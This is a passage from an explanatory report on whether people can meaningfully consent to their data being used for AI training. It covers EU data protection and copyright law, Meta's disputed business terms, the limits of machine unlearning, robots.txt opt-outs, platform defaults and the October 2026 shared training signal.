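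The DPC was especially concerned about people who correspond with someone using an agent. If a friend of Ingrid's connects an agent to her own inbox, the agent can read everything Ingrid has sent her. The friend can agree to this for herself but not for Ingrid, who will probably never know. The DPC also got several companies to commit to not training on sensitive data such as health records, and its talks on this continue. It did not name the companies, so outsiders will find it difficult to check whether they comply.

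### Copyright has its own rule

Data protection law protects the people a text is about, while copyright law protects the owner of its copyright. The ICO stresses that consent means something different in each. If a newspaper licenses an interview with Ingrid to a developer, the developer has permission to copy the article but still needs a lawful basis under the GDPR to use her personal data.

EU copyright law allows training unless the owner objects. Directive 2019/790 permits anyone with lawful access to works to copy them for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Under Article 4(3), owners can opt out by expressly reserving the right, which they must do in a machine-readable form for online content. They can't opt out of mining by research organisations and cultural institutions for scientific research.

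The directive does not entitle owners to payment if they do nothing. It also came late for Ingrid, since member states had until June 2021, two years after she posted, to put it into national law.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, builds on this opt-out. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3). Providers must also publish a summary of their training content. In November 2026 the European Commission confirmed that it had asked some providers for details of the material they use.

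The scope of the mining permission is in some doubt. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models could reproduce, holding that storing the lyrics in a model went beyond the analysis that the permission covers. On that view, memorization is a copyright problem as well as a privacy problem, and even if the owner never opted out, a developer may need a licence for text that its model can repeat.

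### Permission as a condition of doing business

An opt-out gives people little protection if a company can make its customers give it up. In October 2026, Meta announced new terms for business accounts that would have let it crawl websites associated with those accounts and "use any content" from them to develop and train its products. Heer (2026) noted in *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training* that a business seemed able to refuse only by deleting its account.

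Meta said it only wanted accurate information about products for sale. Tameez (2026) reports in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* that the company removed the word "train" from the terms on 16 October, postponed them from 30 October to 20 November, and then paused them indefinitely. Courts in Norway and Brazil had meanwhile issued preliminary orders against the terms.

Most of this dispute was about market power rather than privacy. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) is investigating whether Meta abused a dominant position by giving businesses no choice over the use of their content, but has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law. In Norway, 180 media companies persuaded a court that Meta was dominant and its terms unreasonable. The Norwegian publishers want Meta to respect their reservations against scraping, to use their journalism in AI products only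 under a separate, voluntary and paid agreement, and not to make publishers less visible on its platforms if they refuse, according to the Free Speech Center's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026), an Associated Press story.

The pause left Meta's older terms in place. Southern (2026) notes in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that Meta's existing advertising terms already let it crawl advertisers' sites, including for training.

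### The United States

The United States has no general federal data protection law, so a developer there does not usually need a legal ground to collect personal data. Some states give residents rights over their data, but California's privacy law, for example, largely exempts information that people have made public themselves. Meta's objection form did not appear when Cole looked for it from a US location. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their users, so a company's promise not to train on chats has some legal force.

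American disputes over training are therefore mostly about copyright, particularly fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Heer describes the results so far as mixed. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Four months earlier, a Delaware judge had rejected the defence for a company that trained a legal research tool on a competitor's material. An American in Ingrid's position could in theory sue over her post, but she would first have to register it with the Copyright Office, which very few people do with forum posts.

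## Can a person give informed consent to AI training?

A company can ask for consent even where the law doesn't require it. Suppose a chatbot company asks Ingrid, "May we train our models on your conversations?" and she taps "yes". Whether her answer gives the company meaningful permission depends on the conditions under which she gave it.

Consent to AI training is voluntary if a person can refuse without losing something they need. It is informed if they understand what the company will do and what could go wrong. It is specific if they agree to a particular use, with a separate question for each purpose, and revocable if they can change their mind later and the company can act on that. Most of these conditions were developed in medical ethics after the Second World War, in response to Nazi experiments on prisoners. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) explains that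 the GDPR sets similar conditions for personal data.

### A free choice

Voluntariness is the easiest condition to meet, because a company can offer a user the same chatbot whether or not they agree. Solove (2024) notes in *Murky Consent* that European regulators presume consent is not freely given if a company requires it for a service that doesn't need the data. But companies can often get around such rules because they decide how to frame the exchange. California lets businesses pay customers for their data.

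Payment changes what people agree to. Pournaras, Ballandies and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Privacy Recovery*, recorded more than 27,000 real decisions about sharing smartphone data, some unpaid and some paid. By their measure, people gave up 44% to 46% of their privacy when offered money. Payment isn't coercion, but a high rate of agreement may reflect the fee more than people's views on training.

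### What the company can't tell her

*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) argues that people can agree to the use of their data in training but can't meaningfully agree to everything a model may produce from it. In one of its examples, a voice actor lets a company use her recordings to build a system that narrates audiobooks. The same system could use her voice to endorse a politician, give financial advice or deliver hate speech. Nobody, including the developers, can list in advance everything it might say, and developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. They therefore can't inform her of all the consequences, and her consent isn't specific if the form only mentions "training AI models".

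Taken literally, this argument would also rule out consent to surgery. A surgeon doesn't know whether a particular patient will get an infection, but the patient can still consent because the surgeon knows roughly how many earlier patients got one. A developer could give Ingrid comparable figures for some risks. For example, it could plant made-up biographies in its training data, as Wei and colleagues did, and tell her how often the finished model repeated one that appeared in the data only once.

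Even with such figures, Ingrid would still not know what the model will be used for. The company may sell the same model to hospitals, insurers and recruiters, and next year's model to customers it doesn't have yet. Pistilli and Trevelin's argument is stronger here, because Ingrid can weigh a known risk of leakage but not a use that nobody has thought of.

Pistilli and Trevelin also mention an idea that could narrow the problem. The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill treat consent as a waiver of particular expectations, and Catherine Flick has applied this to information technology. A patient who agrees to surgery waives, for that operation only, her normal expectation that nobody will cut her. On this view, the voice actor can permit imitations of her voice only in audiobooks, without needing to foresee every sentence. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has made deals with two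 AI voice companies that give its members some say over how their voices are used, though Pistilli and Trevelin think it's unclear how well the deals protect them. Limits like these suit a product built around one person's voice better than they suit Ingrid's chats, because a general-purpose model trained on her chats uses the same internal numbers to answer every customer.

### Who reads the notice?

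Accurate information doesn't help if nobody reads it. Solove collects evidence on this problem, most of which is about privacy policies and predates today's chatbots. A 2008 study found that the average policy was 2,514 words long, and estimated that reading privacy policies would take a person about 201 hours a year, or five working weeks. Ten years later, the policies of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964 words. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 52% of people wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps everything it collects confidential.

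Simpler notices don't seem to help. Omri Ben-Shahar and his team tested notices of varying simplicity and found that simplicity had essentially no effect on what people understood or were willing to disclose. Solove admits that after more than 25 years of studying privacy, he doesn't know enough to decide confidently whether to use a smart doorbell. Kyi and colleagues cite several studies in which consent notices left users uninformed and without a sense of control. The notices also appear so often that people stop thinking about them and click whatever makes them go away.

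Solove's main practical objection to consent is that thousands of organisations hold data on each person, so nobody could consider a request from every one of them. This objection is weaker for chatbots, because a person probably uses only two or three and could spare ten minutes to consider each request. A company that wanted informed consent could then quiz users, for example on whether the company can undo the training, and treat a wrong answer as a refusal. Companies have little incentive to do this because they would lose data. The objection applies in full to scraped text, since every developer would have to ask everyone who has ever posted online.

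### Taking it back

Suppose Ingrid agrees in March to let a company train AI models on her conversation with a chatbot, then changes her mind in June. The company can delete the conversation from its dataset, so models it trains later won't learn from it. But it can't easily remove the conversation's influence from a model it trained in April. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model, unlike a database, has no separate entry for each person that an engineer could find and erase. Ingrid's conversation slightly changed a vast number of the model's internal numbers, and everyone else's text changed the same numbers.

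The surest remedy is to train a new model without her chat. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies, notes that training a language model can take months, so a company can't do this for each request. It could save up requests and retrain periodically. According to Pistilli and Trevelin, the French data protection authority recommends this to developers who still hold their training data, unless the burden would be disproportionate.

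A method called SISA reduces the computation needed for retraining. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate small model on each part, saves copies of each model during training and combines the small models' answers. When Ingrid withdraws, the developer retrains only the small model that was trained on her chat, starting from the last copy saved before the chat was used. The drawback is that each small model learns from a fraction of the data, while developers of large chatbots usually want one model that learns from all of it.

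Much research therefore looks for cheaper ways to alter a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. Typically the developer trains it briefly to predict the unwanted text less well, while training it on other text to preserve its abilities. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested three of these machine unlearning methods on a small language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 documents and then tried to make it forget 200 of them. To pass, a method had to do three things:

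- make the 200 documents look no more familiar to the model than documents it had not been fine-tuned on
- change its predictions on those 200 at least half as much as retraining would, with little change on the rest
- leave it almost as good at predicting text as before

Retraining without the 200 documents passed every time, but no version of the three methods that need less computation did. At four of the seven strengths tested for one of these methods, the 200 documents did look unfamiliar to the model on average, but only because the method had severely damaged the model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose at least twelvefold on documents it should have kept. A company that tested only for forgetting would have wrongly reported success. The experiment covers only small models and fine-tuning. An outsider can't repeat it for the pretraining of a commercial model,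 because that would require the original data and a second training run.

A model can also regain what it has forgotten. Companies often round a model's numbers to make it cheaper to run. Unlearning tends to change each number very little, so rounding can erase the change. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) estimates that in one model with eight billion numbers, even a large update moves each by about a millionth, hundreds of times less than one rounding step. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that rounding restored more than 80% of the forgotten knowledge in some settings. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods and found that forgotten content came back when they stored each number in four bits, even in models that had passed an audit beforehand, but not when they used eight bits.

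*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) and *KUDA* (2026) each present a newer unlearning method that does better, with the forgetting largely intact after the model was stored at four-bit precision. Engineers may therefore be able to solve the rounding problem, but a user can't check which method a company used.

A company can also install a filter that stops the chatbot from mentioning Ingrid, but this hides the information without removing it. Bogen and colleagues point out that even if a developer deleted every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, the model might still draw something that resembles him. The product around the model may also hold copies of the information, for instance in a search index or an agent's memory. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) reviewed research up to August 2026 and concluded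 that tests of the model alone can't establish that information has gone from the whole system, or that it will stay gone after later updates.

An honest company would have to tell users that withdrawing consent can keep their chats out of future models but can't reliably remove them from existing ones. Their consent can still be valid, because people validly agree to things they can't undo, such as donating a kidney, if they know this beforehand. The company could also wait a few weeks before training on a chat, so that people can change their minds while deletion still works. But the GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, and a company that relied on consent would struggle to show that a warning and a waiting period met this requirement.

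### Other people in the data

Suppose Ingrid's question about her drug mentions that her mother has epilepsy too. She can't consent for her mother, just as she couldn't for the manager in her forum post. A family photograph may show a sister who posts everything and a brother who has never had an account. Each reply in an exchange of messages reveals something about the message before it.

Small groups can sometimes settle privacy questions among themselves. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which participants negotiated over their privacy preferences and reached agreement in 97.5% of the scenarios, in just over three minutes. The 10,000 members of a forum probably could not do the same. For large groups, Kyi and colleagues propose that randomly chosen panels, which they call consent assemblies, make the decision.

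Genetic data affects many people who don't know they are involved. A parent and child share half their DNA, and distant cousins can share recognizable stretches of it. In 2018 California police identified Joseph DeAngelo, the Golden State Killer, partly from DNA that distant relatives had uploaded to genealogy sites. The method works just as well on innocent people. If Ingrid's cousin donates her genome to train a medical model, the donation also includes some of Ingrid's DNA.

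People who consent to share their data can also expose strangers who don't. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, describe how the American retailer Target tried to identify pregnant customers. Some had told the company by joining its baby shower registry. Analysts worked out what these women tended to buy and looked for the same pattern in other customers' purchases. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because what a few people disclose determines what can be inferred about everyone else. The more closely the people who agree resemble the whole population, the less anyone gains by refusing. If a few thousand people with epilepsy let a company train on their chats, its model might learn to recognize the condition from how other users write. It could then recognize Ingrid's epilepsy even if she had refused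 to let the company train on her chats.

This is the most damaging objection to individual consent, because a better consent screen would make no difference. But a company doesn't necessarily wrong people by learning such a pattern. A study of consenting smokers shows that other smokers are at risk of cancer, and hardly anyone thinks the other smokers should have had a veto. Target's use of the pattern is easier to object to, because the company guessed a private fact about particular women and used the guess to sell them things. A law could forbid companies to infer a person's pregnancy or illness without their permission, which would protect Ingrid even if other patients had shared their data.

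### Repairs from medical research

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A biobank stores blood, DNA and health records for studies that nobody has designed yet, so it can't describe those studies to its donors. Many biobanks use broad consent, under which donors agree to a range of future research and a committee checks that each study falls within that range. About half a million people joined UK Biobank on such terms. Tiered consent lets donors choose which uses to allow, so someone can permit cancer research but refuse commercial use. Dynamic consent gives donors an online account where they can learn about new projects and change their choices.

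A chatbot company could copy these arrangements. Ingrid might allow training for a medical assistant, refuse it for advertising, and get a message whenever the company plans a new use. But the company could honor her choices only if it trained separate models for separate purposes. It can do that in fine-tuning, but a separate pretraining run for each combination of choices would be far too expensive. Dynamic consent would also bring back the stream of requests that people have learned to ignore, and the company would have to decide what to do when Ingrid doesn't reply.

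Broad consent is the least demanding option for everyone, but it relies heavily on the independent committee. Barocas and Nissenbaum observe that by the time a patient sees a consent form, experts have already judged whether the likely benefits justify the risks, so her signature is one safeguard among several. For personal data online, consent has often been the only safeguard, and a company that has it can do almost anything with the data. A company that adopted broad consent without an independent committee would in effect be asking people to agree to any use of their data.

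### Murky consent

Solove doubts that any redesign will make privacy consent genuine. But he doesn't want governments to decide every use of data, since some people gladly trade theirs for a discount. He sees a danger even in opt-in rules, because a company with a recorded "yes" may feel entitled to do more with the data. He proposes recognizing most privacy consent as "murky consent" and letting it permit much less.

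Under this proposal, a company would have to follow stricter procedures when asking for consent to riskier uses. It could not use data in ways that people would not reasonably expect, put its own interests ahead of theirs, or expose them or society to unreasonable risk. Breaking any of these duties would invalidate the consent, even if the person had clicked to agree. Solove gives the example of a company that merely adds AI training to its privacy notice, which would gain no right to train on people's data if they didn't reasonably expect that use.

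This would help Ingrid, because a company could no longer use her tap on "yes" to justify a model that scores customers' health for insurers. But the duty about expectations is weaker than it looks, because what people can reasonably expect depends partly on what companies usually do. If every chatbot company trains on chats, each can argue that its users should have known. The duty of loyalty might close this gap, but a regulator would have to decide when training that benefits the company comes at the user's expense. Solove considers this uncertainty an advantage because it would make companies cautious. He also insists on rigorous enforcement, without which companies would have little reason to be cautious.

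### A request she could answer

A narrower request would avoid most of these problems. Suppose a patients' organisation asks Ingrid to donate her conversations about epilepsy drugs so that it can fine-tune a model to answer questions about them. An independent committee has approved the project, somebody explains it to her and checks that she has understood, and the terms forbid any other use. She knows that she can withdraw only until training begins. The organisation removes what she wrote about her mother, or asks for her mother's consent too. Ingrid's consent would then seem complete.

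Better design can't bring pretraining on the open web up to this standard, because the ICO's objections to relying on consent for scraped data would still apply. Any justification for the practice has to rest on something other than individual consent, such as its public benefits or limits on how companies may use the model.

Ordinary chats fall in between. The company can ask Ingrid, but she knows so little about what she would be agreeing to in general-purpose training that her consent should allow only uses that an outside body would also accept. She doesn't need to predict what a model will do to refuse to contribute to it, so a company can treat her refusal as binding even if she never read the notice.

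## How do opt-outs work, and who sets them?

Ingrid can change a setting to opt out of training on her chats, but she has no such setting for her forum post. Only the forum's owner can refuse crawlers, through the site's robots.txt file, and another company often wrote that file.

### Naming a crawler

Robots.txt is a plain text file at a fixed address on a website. The forum's file might look like this:

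```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /messages/
```

Each group begins with a crawler's name and lists the paths it should stay out of. A single slash means the whole site, so the first two groups exclude GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and CCBot, which belongs to Common Crawl. The asterisk covers every crawler the file doesn't name. Anthropic's ClaudeBot would therefore skip the private messages and download everything else, including Ingrid's post.

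The rules for reading robots.txt files are in RFC 9309, a 2022 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main body for internet standards. A crawler should follow the group of rules that names it and ignore the group marked with an asterisk, which is for crawlers the file doesn't name. If two rules in a group conflict, the one with the longer path applies, so an owner can block crawlers from a whole site except one folder. A site without a robots.txt file sets no restrictions on crawlers.

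Owners can only name crawlers they know about. In 2019 the forum's owner could have blocked CCBot but not GPTBot, which OpenAI did not introduce until 2023. A company's fame also affects how often owners block its crawlers. Longpre and colleagues found that in April 2024 the largest sites in the training collection C4 closed 25.9% of their text to OpenAI's crawlers, 13.3% to Anthropic's and 4.1% to Meta's. These differences probably arose because owners had heard of ChatGPT, or had copied a list from someone who had, rather than because so many objected to OpenAI but were happy to help Meta.

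A crawler's name also doesn't show what the company will do with the page. Large developers have partly solved this by running separate crawlers. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search, and ChatGPT-User to fetch a page when a user asks the chatbot to read it. Few sites use the distinction. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) examined the robots.txt files of 569 startups in October 2026. Only 15 blocked a training crawler but not the AI search crawlers, and 467 named no AI crawler at all. Startups want attention, so publishers probably block more often.

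Website owners can't exclude their pages from AI training alone when dealing with Common Crawl. Blocking its crawler, CCBot, also keeps the pages from researchers and archivists who rely on the same collection.

### The surge of 2023 and 2024

Website owners began shutting out AI crawlers in large numbers in mid-2023, just after OpenAI and Google published names that sites could block. Longpre and colleagues found this in their 2024 audit of archived robots.txt files and terms of service going back to 2016. They examined 14,000 domains from three training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They chose about 4,000 because these supplied the most text, and drew the other 10,000 at random from domains that appear in all three.

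The audit counted text as restricted if its site completely blocked at least one of seven organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl. The restricted share of the whole collections rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. News sites changed most, from 3% to nearly 45%.

These figures overstate how much text was off limits to any one developer, because a site that blocked only OpenAI counted as restricted. They also describe what a new crawl would lose if it respected the files. Anyone could still download the text already in the three collections.

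Longpre and colleagues forecast that a further 2% to 4% of the text would become restricted by April 2025. Mehri and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues, who tracked popular sites for a 2025 Internet Measurement Conference paper, found an initial surge and then slower growth.

Many sites restricted crawling in their terms of service instead of in robots.txt. By 2024, such terms covered 45% of the text in C4, and they often contradicted the same site's robots.txt. Most crawlers ignore terms of service, so a restriction stated only there had little effect on what they collected.

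### Refusing a use instead of a crawler

Several newer signals let website owners refuse training without knowing who might do it. One is the Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol (TDMRep). The owner puts the refusal in a small file, in a tag inside the page, or in the header, which is technical information the server sends with each page. Few website owners use it. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, surveyed websites in five European countries and found that TDMRep was the main signal in at most 1.73% of opt-outs in any country.

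Content Signals have spread further. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other companies' websites, introduced them in September 2025. They add a line to robots.txt:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

This permits search engines to list the site but refuses AI training on its content. A third setting covers whether an AI may use a page to produce its answers.

The IETF's AI Preferences group is working on a common opt-out standard and has adopted two drafts. One defines the uses an owner can permit or refuse, and the other specifies how to attach that choice to a page. *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) uses the line "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" to refuse training, which can go in robots.txt or in the HTTP header. The group has largely agreed on what "training" and "search" mean, but its members still disagree about the use of pages when an AI answers a question.

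Crawlers skip opt-out lines they don't recognise, so a new kind of line has no effect on a developer's crawler until the developer updates it to read that line. Similarly, a TDMRep file has no effect on a company that doesn't look for one.

### The shared signal of October 2026

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a signal designed to avoid this weakness, and Anthropic disclosed that it had started to build support for it. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the proposal. In *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, Kelley keeps the existing grammar of robots.txt but puts the name of a use where the name of a crawler would normally go. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the sample group:

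```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

No crawler has this name, but a participating company looks up the group as if one did and treats the result as the owner's decision about training. In this example, the owner refuses training on everything except the press kit. The owner doesn't need to list any companies, and the refusal covers participating companies the owner has never heard of.

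Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, notes that an asterisk group never counts as this signal, and that a file without the new group expresses no shared preference. Owners who have already blocked crawlers by name therefore still have to add the new lines. The signal doesn't block crawling, so a company can still download the page, provided it doesn't train on it.

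None of the companies honoured the signal when they announced it. Microsoft set a date of 1 February 2027 and Google is aiming for early 2027. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises support "in the coming months", calls the effort voluntary, and says its existing crawler controls will continue to apply. Anthropic gave no date.

The proposal is a draft, not a standard. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026), Alissa Cooper, director of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a policy research centre, explains that anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF and that people submit more than 1,000 a year. The AI Preferences group has not adopted this one. But Cooper thinks it may become the usual way to refuse training, whatever the IETF decides, if site owners rewrite their files to suit four of the largest companies.

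Cooper is more critical of what the signal leaves out. An owner can't use it to permit or refuse search, although Google and Microsoft together run almost the entire web search market. It also doesn't cover grounding, which means giving a model web pages to draw on while it answers. If a newspaper refuses training, a chatbot could still fetch this morning's article and summarise it, and the reader might never visit the newspaper's site.

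Google and Microsoft fill this gap differently. Google will treat the shared signal as a block on Google-Extended, an older control that covers both training and grounding, the use of web pages to inform answers, in its Gemini apps. A site that refuses training will therefore also be excluded from the pages Gemini draws on. Explicitly allowing Google-Extended keeps a site available for Gemini's answers but also permits training. Google's AI search features have a separate control, which includes sites unless the owner changes it. Microsoft is adding a separate grounding setting, so owners can refuse training and still have their sites appear in answers from its Copilot assistant.

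Microsoft's change shows how an opt-out can lapse without the owner doing anything. Some sites have refused training or grounding with two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache. On 1 March 2027 Microsoft will stop treating these tags as AI preferences, and pages without a new grounding setting will count as permitting grounding. Sasson notes that once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it disregards the old tags on all the other pages, so an owner who converts only a few pages loses the old opt-out on the rest. Owners therefore have to keep following the trade press to preserve a choice they made years ago.

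### Who writes the file

Most small websites run on another company's software or hosting, and that company often writes the site's robots.txt file. In October 2026 Lawenda measured how often this happens across 3,445,751 reachable sites, drawn from every domain in recent Common Crawl crawls with a Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian or German national ending. The study compared each site's file with the templates of known platforms and hosting companies, looked for files that were identical on several sites, and counted the rest as individual.

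Only 1.3% of sites (45,837) opted out of AI training, with rates ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Platform and hosting defaults, which apply unless the site owner changes them, accounted for 78% of opt-outs in the Czech Republic, 71% in Slovakia, and between 15% and 20% in the other three countries.

Most of the difference comes from Shoptet, an e-commerce platform that serves the Czech and Slovak markets. Shoptet preselects a setting that allows search, refuses training and leaves AI answers open. About 60% of its Czech shops carry the resulting line. Archived copies of 25 shops' files show that 23 gained the line between early August and mid-September 2026, so Shoptet seems to have added it in a single update. A survey in July would probably have found that fewer than 1% of these Czech sites opted out.

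Defaults set 78% of the Czech opt-outs. Excluding these lowers the Czech opt-out rate from 3.82% to 0.84%, and excluding Germany's default opt-outs lowers the German rate from 0.70% to between 0.56% and 0.60%. The gap between the two countries shrinks from more than three percentage points to about a quarter of a point, so the original gap is very weak evidence of whether Czechs and Germans feel differently about AI.

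This calculation assumes that none of the shop owners would have opted out on their own. Some might have, but probably not many. Cloudflare offers a ready-made robots.txt that blocks AI crawlers, and in each of the five countries, at most 2.1% of the sites it serves had switched it on. Squarespace, a website builder, has a similar option, which 0.19% of its sites had switched on. Shoptet's shops make up roughly 5% of the Czech list, so if 2.1% of them had opted out unprompted, the Czech rate would be about 0.94% instead of 0.84%.

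A bigger problem is that the lists came from Common Crawl, which follows robots.txt and so rarely records sites that block it. To measure the effect, Lawenda also drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry, the only one of the five that publishes its full list. In this sample, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, and defaults accounted for 30% of the opt-outs rather than 71%. Excluding opt-outs set by default leaves about 3% of sites in the registry sample, compared with less than 1% on the Common Crawl list.

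Defaults matter a great deal, but the 78% figure probably exaggerates their share of refusals across the whole Czech web. Site owners didn't write all of the remaining refusals themselves, either. A check of the files on the five lists suggested that software had generated 43% of the files. Some owners also copy a block list from elsewhere, and among sites that block crawlers by name, between 20% and 42% name the crawlers of only one company.

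Popular sites opt out more often. Of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31.3% opted out. This helps explain why Longpre and colleagues found such high opt-out rates among the sites that supply the most training text, while the typical bakery's or plumber's site has expressed no preference.

### Is a default anyone's consent?

Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets for its users "delegated consent". The term fits loosely, because delegation normally means that someone asked the delegate to act, and a shop owner who has never opened Shoptet's AI settings hasn't asked Shoptet to do so.

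Refusing training by default can still be justified. This owner has not consented to training whether or not the line is in her file. The line only means that developers can no longer treat her silence as permission. A default that permits training needs more justification, because it lets a company act on an agreement that nobody made. The owner can also reverse a refusal later, but she can't easily remove her text from a trained model.

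But a default refusal may go against what the owner wants. Someone who sells handmade candles may be glad if a model learns about them. Shoptet's setting leaves search open, so the shop loses little. The Polish platform IdoSell goes further. The file there blocks AI crawlers until the merchant changes a setting, and 95.2% of the 2,558 shops in the survey still have the block. Many of those merchants probably never considered whether to keep it.

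Developers can exploit this doubt. In 2012 Microsoft turned on Do Not Track by default in a new version of Internet Explorer. This browser signal asks websites not to track a user across the web. An American advertising industry body responded that companies didn't have to honour a signal that the browser's maker had set. An AI developer could dismiss platform defaults in the same way, and Lawenda notes that the law hasn't settled whether a default counts as the rightholder's decision. Defaults protect people who would never opt out themselves, but they may also make it easier for developers to ignore deliberate opt-outs.

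Asking each owner once, when they set up the site, would produce better evidence of what owners want. Cloudflare has done this since July 2025 by asking the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. Some owners will click through without reading, as people do with consent notices, but the answer will at least come from someone who was shown the question. For owners who never answer, refusal is the safer default, but it shouldn't be counted as evidence of what they think about AI.

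The new shared signal gives platforms even more influence. Shoptet's current line doesn't count as the signal, so thousands of Czech shops won't have one until Shoptet adds it. Shoptet could do that in a single update, and most of the owners would probably not notice.

### Whether crawlers comply

RFC 9309 states that robots.txt rules "are not a form of access authorization", so a crawler that ignores them can still load the page.

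Kim and colleagues ran the best test of compliance, which they presented at the same 2025 conference as the study of popular sites. They put robots.txt files with different rules on their own servers and recorded how often bots fetched the files and obeyed them. According to Mehri and colleagues' summary, compliance varied with the type of bot and fell as the rules became stricter. This weakens opt-outs, because a ban on the whole site is about the strictest rule possible. The experiment also covered only bots that identify themselves, so it left out scrapers that pose as ordinary browsers to avoid detection.

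Site owners who want to enforce an opt-out, rather than just request it in robots.txt, can use a firewall or a company such as Cloudflare to block crawlers from receiving their pages. This works only against crawlers that the blocker can recognise. These blocks don't appear in robots.txt, so surveys of those files miss some of the sites that refuse crawlers.

It will be harder for outsiders to check whether companies comply with the new shared signal. If the forum blocks GPTBot by name and GPTBot downloads a page anyway, the visit shows up in the forum's server logs. But if the forum refuses only training, a visit doesn't show a violation, because the company may be fetching the page for search. The forum's owner would need to know what went into the training data, which commercial developers rarely publish in enough detail.

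### What an opt-out can't reach

Even if every crawler complied and every owner chose carefully, Ingrid would have no say, because she doesn't own the forum. The IETF's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that a preference in robots.txt implies only that it came from the server. The owner may block crawlers to sell a licence to the archive, or admit them to attract visitors, but the file doesn't record what the members want in either case.

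Robots.txt rules apply to individual paths, so a forum could narrow this gap by giving each member an opt-out switch and listing the threads of members who use it in the file. But a thread also contains other people's replies, and some of those people may want to contribute to training. If the forum listed only threads started by members who opted out, Ingrid's replies in threads started by other members would stay open to crawlers unless those members had opted out too.

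A robots.txt file also covers only the site it sits on, not copies of its content elsewhere. If another patient pasted Ingrid's advice into a blog, or a second website copied the whole forum, the robots.txt files on those sites would govern the copies, which Ingrid may not know exist. An opt-out signal in the page's header or in a tag inside the page doesn't help much either, since someone who copies the text leaves the signal behind.

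Opt-outs are also not retroactive. A developer could check the forum's current file again before each training run and drop pages whose owner has since refused. This would keep Ingrid's post out of the next model, but not out of existing copies of the data. The text in C4, for example, comes from a crawl in April 2019. If that crawl picked up Ingrid's post, the post would still be in C4 even if the forum blocked every crawler today.

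## Can a capable model be trained on permitted data alone?

People who call training data "permitted" can mean three things. They may mean only that nobody has objected, because the website's robots.txt file doesn't disallow AI crawlers. They may mean that the owner released the work under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. Or they may mean that the person who wrote the text, or who appears in the photograph, specifically agreed to AI training.

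Ingrid's forum post counts as permitted in the weakest sense as long as the forum's owner hasn't blocked crawlers. It has an open licence only if the forum publishes its members' posts under one, as some question-and-answer sites do. Ingrid hasn't personally agreed to its use in training. Researchers have trained large, useful language models on text nobody had objected to, and smaller ones on openly licensed text. Nobody appears to have trained a general-purpose language model entirely on text whose writers each agreed to that use.

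### Leaving out websites that object

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) measures what a model loses when its developer respects opt-outs. This loss, which the paper calls the data compliance gap, is the difference in test scores between two models trained identically except that one's data excludes pages from websites that refuse AI crawlers.

The researchers started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages filtered from Common Crawl. Many of the sites had begun blocking AI crawlers after Common Crawl copied them, so the researchers checked each site's rules as of January 2025 and dropped pages from sites that blocked AI crawlers by then. This removed 8% of the tokens. They trained one model on the full collection and another on the filtered one. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was trained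 on 100 billion tokens.

On ten standard tests, the model trained with opted-out data averaged 42.5% and the model trained without it averaged 42.8%. For a third model, the team also excluded 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out, and the average was 42.6%.

The near-tie is weaker evidence than it seems. The model that respected opt-outs led only because it scored 5.3 points higher on one test. On the other nine, it trailed by about 0.3 points on average. The models were also too small to do well on some of the tests, and a test that no model can do can't reveal a gap. On one test with five options per question, all three models scored about 20%, the score expected from guessing. Finally, both models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment measured the effect of losing particular websites rather than the effect of having 8% less data. A developer that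 already uses every good page it can find would face both effects.

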